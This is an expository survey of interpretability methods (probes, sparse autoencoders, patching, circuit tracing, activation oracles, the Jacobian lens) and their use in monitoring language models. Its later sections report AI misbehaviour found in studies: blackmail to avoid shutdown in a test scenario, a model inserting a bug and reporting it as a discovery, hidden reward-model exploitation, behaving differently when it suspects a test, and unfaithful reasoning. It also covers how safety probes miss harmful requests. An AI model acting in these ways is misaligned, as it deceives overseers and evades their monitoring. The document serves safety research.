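
Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the weighted sum of the activations, plus b, into a probability. With activations of 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −1, and a constant of −1, the total is 1 and the probability is about 0.73.

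To train the probe, the regulator needs applicants whose place of birth is on record. She runs the bank's network on them, saves the activations from one layer, and adjusts w and b until the probe's outputs fit the records, leaving the network's own parameters unchanged. She then tests the probe on new applicants. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) probed language models using the activations at the last token, because by then the network has processed the whole text. Their tasks included identifying which names belonged to basketball players and which headlines ran on a front page.

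*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the many studies that use probes on language models and describes the method's limitations. The main one is that a probe can read a property that the network doesn't use. The toy loan network has three activations, for income, savings and "has both". A probe that adds the first two and subtracts twice the third gives 1 for applicants with exactly one of the two assets and 0 for everyone else, although no neuron in the network represents "exactly one". If a fourth neuron copied the applicant's place of birth but had a weight of zero on its connection to the output, a probe could read place of birth perfectly, yet removing that neuron would not change the loan scores.

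Another problem is that a large probe may learn to work out the answer itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out. Its success then reflects its own computation more than the network's. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, which can do little more than take a weighted sum of the network's activations.

Probes can also learn shortcuts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tests probes that detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open-weight model from Google. One probe was 99.6% accurate on new requests from its training collection, but only 29.5% and 34.2% accurate on two other collections of harmful requests. It still classified 84.6% of ordinary instructions correctly, so its main failure was missing harmful requests with unfamiliar wording.

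Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, got nearly the opposite result in 2025. Their linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even in other datasets and with disguises that were absent from the training data. The training data may explain the difference. The DeepMind team had removed formatting differences between harmful and harmless examples, such as brackets at the end, and added harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous request contains. A probe that reacts only to alarming words would get these prompts wrong in training. However, the two studies used different models and data, so this explanation is a guess.

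### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead builds its own dictionary of learned features, without any labels. It is meant to undo superposition, which spreads each feature over many neurons. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an introduction to the method, which in a common form has these three parts:

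Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_pre) + b_enc)

Decoder: â = W_dec z + b_dec

Loss: ‖â − a‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder turns the activations a into z, which has one value for each feature in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder uses z to compute â, an approximation of a. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and the b terms are constants. The first part of the loss is the squared error between a and â. The second part, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in z, multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. This penalty pushes most of the values in z to zero.

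In this example, a layer has three neurons and a dictionary of four features, and all the constants are zero. The encoder and decoder both use the directions in this table as weights. A French text about a dog produces the activations (3, 2, 0).

| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Dog | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Date | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
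| Refund | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | −2.5 | 0 |

The decoder adds three times the French direction to twice the dog direction and recovers (3, 2, 0) exactly. The values 4, 3, 1 and 2 would also reproduce the same activations, but they add up to 10 instead of 5. With λ at 0.1, their penalty is 1 rather than 0.5, so training favours the description with two features.

The restoration is not always exact. If a French text (3) asks for a refund (2), the activations are (2, −1, −1). The weighted sum for "refund" is then zero, and the rectifier removes the negative sums for "dog" and "date". The decoder returns (2, 0, 0), so anyone who reads only the features will not learn that the text asks for a refund.

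Real dictionaries are much larger. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries with between about 16,000 and 1 million features for Gemma-2-9B, another Google model. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest values for each token.

Training gives the features numbers but no names. To name one, researchers collect texts in which its value is high and texts in which it is low, and prompt a language model to identify what the first group has in common. They can then test the name by having a model mark which new texts contain the proposed concept and comparing the marks with the feature's values. Peng and colleagues show one feature that is active on mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. Another, from speeches in the US Congress, responds to complaints that Congress is doing nothing.

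An average score for such labels can make a dictionary look more interpretable than it is. Smith and colleagues point out that the average counts every feature equally, so a few features that are always active and that no one can interpret hardly lower it.

### Are sparse autoencoders better than simpler tools?

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers have tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and five standard methods for training a probe directly on the model's activations. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then added probes that used only 16 or 128 autoencoder features to the candidates. These probes were selected for 14 tasks, but the average test AUC fell slightly.

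The researchers also tested conditions in which a dictionary of meaningful features ought to help, such as having few training examples or many wrong labels. It gave no consistent advantage there either. When the test texts differed from the training texts, such as by being in another language, the dictionary probes often did worse than plain ones. The eight features selected for recognising the phrase "living room" included one labelled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong, simple method for comparison.

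The DeepMind team's work on harmful requests supported the same conclusion. A single dictionary feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than a plain linear probe on new kinds of request. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such single concept. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several, since they had helped it find the formatting differences in its own data.

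Peng and colleagues defend the method by distinguishing between detecting known concepts and discovering new ones. A plain probe has an advantage in detecting a known concept, since a restored activation cannot contain more information than the original. But a probe needs the concept in advance, so it cannot find one that nobody has named yet. With a dictionary, a researcher who wonders why people click on some headlines can select the features that best predict clicks and read their labels.

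The argument fits the results so far, though one of its two main examples is Movva's own earlier research. It does not depend on the network using the features in the dictionary, because a feature can suggest a good hypothesis about headlines either way. But whether the network uses them matters a great deal for explaining the model itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A low restoration error is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary contains the right features.

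### Copying an activation from one run to another

An investigator can test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a technique that saves activations from one run of a model and uses them to replace activations in a run on a different input. Other names for the technique include causal tracing and interchange intervention.

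*PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs.

1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the investigator saves its activations.
2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
3. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token the investigator replaces the activation with the one saved from the same place in the first run.

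If the third run gives "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. Partial shifts count too. If the probability of "Paris" is 90% in the first run, 1% in the second and 60% in the third, copying the activation restored about two thirds of the lost probability. Researchers repeat the third run for many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts, and plot the results by layer.

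Some positive results are trivial. Copying the first layer's activations for the building's name has much the same effect as typing a different name, and copying the last layer's activation at the final token copies a finished answer. Copying activations from the layers in between is more informative, because it shows where the model moves the information from the name to the end of the prompt.

In the toy loan network, an applicant with income and savings has activations of 1, 1 and 1 and a score of 0.9. An applicant with income alone has activations of 1, 0 and 0 and a score of 0.5. Copying either the "has both" activation or the savings activation from the first applicant's run into the second's raises her score to 0.7, and copying both raises it to 0.9. Copying the place-of-birth activation leaves her score at 0.5 because the network does not use that neuron, which a probe could not have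 revealed.

In this example, copying only "has both" makes the network represent an applicant who has both assets but no savings, a combination no real applicant produces. A large network's response to such an unnatural state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. A copy that changes nothing is also inconclusive, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

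a′ = a + αv

Here v is the direction, which can be that of a dictionary feature, and α sets the strength. In the best-known case, which Peng and colleagues mention, Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that brought up the bridge in all its answers.

Steering with dictionary features has done poorly as a way to control models. In a 2025 evaluation by Wu and co-authors, which Peng and colleagues summarise, asking the model to include a concept worked better, and so did further training. Steering is more useful as an experiment. If adding a feature's direction changes the output in line with the feature's label, later layers respond to that direction in roughly the expected way. This does not show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, particularly if the effect appears only at a strength that never occurs naturally.

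### Tracing a circuit

Patching can locate important activations but does not describe the steps between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from Anthropic meant to describe these steps by rebuilding part of the model from readable features.

Each layer of a language model contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each token. The method replaces the blocks of neurons with a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder restores the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts what the neurons would have sent out, so it can stand in for them. Its features read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

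z(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) a(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) z(1) + … + W_dec(l→l) z(l)

In these formulas, a(l) is the transcoder's input at layer l, z(l) contains the values of that layer's features, and ŷ(l) is the predicted output of the layer's neurons. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. As with an autoencoder, training penalises both the prediction error and the number and size of the active features.

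| | Small 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |

When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its neurons, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those on which the original was wrong or very confident. To study a single prompt, they therefore add the transcoder's errors back in at each layer and keep the attention patterns from the original run. These corrections force the rebuilt model to give exactly the original output for that prompt.

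With attention fixed, one feature's influence on another is its value multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A feature with a value of 2 and a connection of weight 0.4 contributes 0.8 to the next feature, which adds up all such contributions. Software draws the features as points and their contributions as arrows, which Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least influential points reduces the number of points about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

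### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They gave it the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

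The graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features and lead to "say Austin". It also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes together.

The graph describes the rebuilt model, so the researchers tested its findings on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

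In a second case, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made it write a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, inserting a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied, either because the transcoder lacks the right features or because the model does not always plan.

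The graph for 36 + 59 shows two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying a one, but the graph gives no evidence that it used this method. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92, so this account is only roughly right.

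Some of these experiments require unusually strong interventions. Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their usual value to make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite. These features were taken from an English prompt, but they also worked in French and Chinese.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter and cover only a small fraction of what the model computes.

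One reason these graphs fail is that they hold attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to features that mark the correct option, but did not show why the model treated 1945 as correct, because the model had made that choice through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain attention patterns by the features that produce them.

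Reconstruction error is another limitation. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly every point in the graph over the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace why the model refused. A concept may also be split among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them.

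They also checked the graphs more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions were reasonably good for the next layer but much worse many layers later. A graph is a good source of hypotheses about a particular prompt, but each important arrow still needs to be tested by experiment.

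### Use on frontier models

Researchers outside Anthropic can apply the method to open-weight models using software the company released in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

Most of the evidence about the leading closed models comes from system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. One concern in them is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes experiments that use probes to look for internal representations of being tested, and others that suppress those representations.

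In 2026 Anthropic used attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that steering the model to suppress its representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly misuse and obedience to harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Results on other tests changed little.

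Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may behave somewhat worse when it does not suspect a test, which would make ordinary tests too optimistic. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also protect it in real use. Researchers could compare the two explanations by measuring how active these representations are during real attempts at misuse. If they are as active as in tests, the second explanation becomes more likely.

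Anthropic has also used features for monitoring. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, from the same website, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during post-training and looked for features linked to deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

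Such a feature can be active because the model is deceiving someone, or perhaps because it is reading or writing about deception. Reviewers can therefore use a flag to choose which transcripts to read, but not to settle what happened in them. The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence, because the dictionary may lack the relevant feature. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that finding no problem in a model with their own method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe. A linear probe is often the better monitor for a concern that developers can name in advance. Smith and colleagues suggest that probes could already monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour with little computation. The failures reported in *False Sense of Security* are a reason to test such a probe on unfamiliar requests first.

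## Describing a model's internal states and reasoning in words

The features and graphs in the previous section need labels before anyone can read them. Newer methods produce words directly. Some answer questions about a model's activations or describe them in sentences, and one lists the words that an activation makes the model likely to write. A model's chain of thought is already in words. All of this text can sound plausible even when it is false, so readers need a way to check it that doesn't depend on how it sounds.

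### Asking a second model about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, called the target. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one from a copy of the target. They run the target on a text and save its activations at one layer. They then give the copy a prompt that contains the layer's number, a placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question, such as whether the text is a positive review. Early in the copy's processing of this prompt, software adds a saved activation at each placeholder:

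h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the copy's own activation at the placeholder, v is the saved activation, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to the length of h and adds it to h. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the formula rescales v to (0, 5) and gives (3, 9). The copy then processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

The copy has to learn to use these additions, so the researchers trained it on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the copy answered questions about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the saved activations.

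Finding information that appears nowhere in the text is a harder test for an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a larger model followed instructions encoded in its prompt, and the oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles had never received activations from a fine-tuned model during training, so what they had learned generalized beyond their training tasks.

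The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tests but did worse on the third. The black-box method doesn't look at activations. It has the target complete a user's message that begins with words such as "The secret is".

### How far to trust an oracle's answer

An oracle that is right 21% of the time gives almost four wrong answers for every right one. Other answers are too vague to be right or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that Jakkli and co-authors tried oracles on safety tasks and found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check. A description such as "the model is considering how to respond" would fit almost any activation.

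Torrielli and colleagues looked for a confidence score that would separate right answers from wrong ones. They tested four oracles on the secret-word game, where accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%. Prompting an oracle to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. One oracle rated both a right and a wrong answer 100%, and its average rating was higher when it was wrong.

Repeating the question worked better. The researchers sampled twenty answers and used the share of the most common one as the confidence. In the same two cases, this gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. This measure can still mislead, because an oracle that makes the same mistake every time will get a high confidence score.

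The best method was to list the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities the oracle gave them. This raised accuracy for every oracle, more than doubling it in one case, probably because an oracle answering in free text can produce a generic word such as "secret" instead of the right one. If a bank used a language model to assess applicants, a regulator could use this method to ask about an applicant's place of birth by listing countries. The method only helps investigators who already know what kind of secret to look for.

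Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the very model under investigation made the oracle worse. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of each version. The table gives the results for the versions that offered hints and were fine-tuned on no other material.

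| Model whose activations the oracle learned from | Named the hidden word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| The version hiding this word | 35% | 51% |

Probes could still recover the word from the activations of oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached those oracles but didn't appear in their answers. This may be because the word was present in all of the oracle's training examples and never helped answer a question, so the oracle learned to disregard it. The differences were smaller for versions of the target trained to refuse all questions about the secret, which were harder for every oracle to read. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore poor evidence that the target doesn't represent it, particularly if the oracle learned from that same target.

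### Turning an activation into text and back

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, but nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that instead tests a description by whether the activation can be rebuilt from it. The method uses two models that start as copies of the target model.

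1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and calculates an activation from them.

Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it generates descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely.

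The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L is the average error and L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If L₀ is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Untrained copies write nonsense when they receive an activation this way, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries after the researchers prompted it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each text ended. This initial training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Because of it, the descriptions took their style, and perhaps some of their assumptions, from another model's guesses.

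The method helped researchers investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. Anyone with the data can confirm this without trusting the descriptions.

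### Why a false description can still rebuild an activation

A low reconstruction error shows that the text carries information about the activation, but the text could still be false. For example, the two models could develop a private code in which "rabbit" means a refund. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished systems for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

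A wrong detail can help the reconstructor even without a code. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. The name may still bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original because it relates to Korean history. The researchers tested this by deleting statements one at a time. On average, deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false statements on a related subject damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

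False statements about the text remained common throughout training. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure accuracy only for statements about the text, because anyone can check those against the text itself, and there is no comparable record for checking statements about what the model is planning or has inferred.

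Descriptions of a model's internal states can be tested by changing those states. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Researchers took the description of the model's activation at the last character of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt an activation from each version of the description. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activations at that character. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, while a random change of the same kind had less effect.

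The number experiment is better evidence than an earlier test in which the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, and the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. That edit may simply have made the model more likely to use the word "mouse", whereas changing "reward" to "penalty" introduced no odd number. But the number experiment is fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's choices and the team could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

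The researchers also tested the method in a mock audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This model had been trained on invented research about flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and trained to exploit those flaws while hiding that it did so. With the descriptions, AI auditors could find the cause of its behavior even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them.

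However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so its parameters also encoded the invented research. When its descriptions mention that research, the information may come from those parameters and not from the activation. This matters to someone who wants to know what the model computed at that token, but not to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned. The layer also matters, because verbalizers for a later layer never mentioned reward models.

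The method is impractical for describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens.

### Finding the words a model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens involves no second model, so there is nothing to make up a sentence. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in an activation would alter the model's later output, and average this over many texts:

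J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the activation at one layer and token t, and h_final(t′) is the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 texts. J is a table of numbers that converts any activation at that layer into its typical effect on the final layer. The model's last step then turns this effect into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the researchers read the tokens with the highest scores.

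Averaging across texts separates a general tendency from a coincidence. Suppose one direction raises the score for "Paris" by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in three texts, an average of 0.6. Another raises it by 1.5 in the first text but lowers it by 0.75 in each of the others, an average of zero. The lens links only the first direction with "Paris", even though the second raised the score more in the first text.

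One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens returned "spider", a word that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

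A model can use the same direction in several computations. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together. Across 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present in the activations. Replacements worked least often for number words, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because it represents them in directions that the lens does not match to a token.

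### What lies outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that a few of these directions can combine to form. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but it has a disproportionate influence on reasoning with hidden steps. For 90 questions that required a hidden middle step, the researchers used averaged activations instead of the lens to find a direction for that step, then split the direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part produced the predicted answer 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger outside part produced it 28% of the time, and only 6% of the time when they held the inside part fixed.

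Many other computations hardly depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French".

| Task | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
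| Notice an inserted French sentence | noticed | noticed |

The model clearly uses other information about the language to write Spanish. Similarly, when the model only had to break lines of text at the right width, no character count appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, the count appeared there, and changing it changed the answer.

The lens gives an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could become practised enough to bypass the J-space, and they cannot predict which tasks will use it. The lens returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some of its readings in later layers make no sense to people. It can also show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, appears as two separate words.

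A list of words also leaves out how the words are related. "Fake" appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that a tester had invented. It also appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in some software and was about to insert one and report it as a discovery. A reader needs the rest of the transcript to tell whether the model had recognised somebody else's deception or was preparing its own.

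The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes share a small amount of information. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they accept that the J-space has limited capacity and supplies the same information to many computations. They also say it differs from the workspace in the brain because its directions run through the same neurons that carry everything else, and because the model largely lacks the continuing feedback that sustains activity in the brain.

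Dehaene and Naccache questioned an estimate that the J-space holds about 25 active concepts, because several tokens can describe one idea. In later tests with lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point, and one or two in any single layer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His replication matters because most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's closed models, which outsiders cannot examine in this way.

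### Does a chain of thought match the computation?

Training a model to produce good answers does not by itself make its chain of thought faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying a one, but its circuit graph showed no sign of that method.

Researchers can test the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought by asking a question first without a hint, then with one, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer changes to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may not apply to their successors.

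The reward for even numbers worked like a hint for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed it without mentioning it. But picking a number takes no written reasoning, so that case reveals little about longer chains of thought. Tests of evaluation awareness cover more varied tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any description indicated that the model recognised a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned being tested.

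The measure gave false alarms in 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. But, as expected, it rose when the researchers steered the model towards representing a test, fell when they steered it away, and never rose when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but they are not the probability that the model takes a situation for a test, because examining more tokens would raise them.

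A model's written reasoning may still describe a real cause of its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. In 71% of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So its statements that the scenario was a test described something that affected its behaviour. This was only one influence, because the model still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs, often giving ethical reasons.

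### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the steps. It computes each token with a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than those layers can carry out, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input for later tokens. The written steps are then part of the computation, so changing a number in them should change what follows.

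An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this. They removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, across a range of layers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps holding results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

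Which problems need written steps depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent in successively later layers. Someone reading the output would have seen only 49. As models become able to do more in a single pass, a chain of thought that was once necessary may become optional, and the model could then leave out steps or write ones it did not use.

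A model's answer may not follow from its written reasoning, even when that reasoning is sound. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a problem for which Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 in its chain of thought, then answered 48. They had suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer from its training data. In such a case, the written steps may accurately record one computation while a different one produces the answer.

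A chain of thought that a model needs to complete a task may also omit the model's reasons for pursuing a goal. A model might have to write down the steps to plan a complicated fraud, which would give a monitor something to find. But it could favour one applicant over another without such a plan, and it could write a correct calculation of both applicants' incomes without mentioning why it chose one of them.

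## Testing whether an explanation is true

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the scans found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same test to machine learning. An investigator runs an explanation method on a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. If the method still produces a convincing explanation, a similar explanation of a trained network is not enough to show that the network learned what the explanation describes.

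### Finding sentiment in a random network

The paper's demonstration uses a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random parameters. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, and condensed the averages into fewer numbers. Some of these numbers correlated significantly with whether a review was favourable. Anyone who checks 1,000 unrelated numbers at the usual threshold of 0.05 can expect about 50 such correlations by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of checks, which gives 0.00005 for 1,000 checks. The researchers do not expect their correlations to survive this correction. The salmon study's analysis also lacked such a correction.

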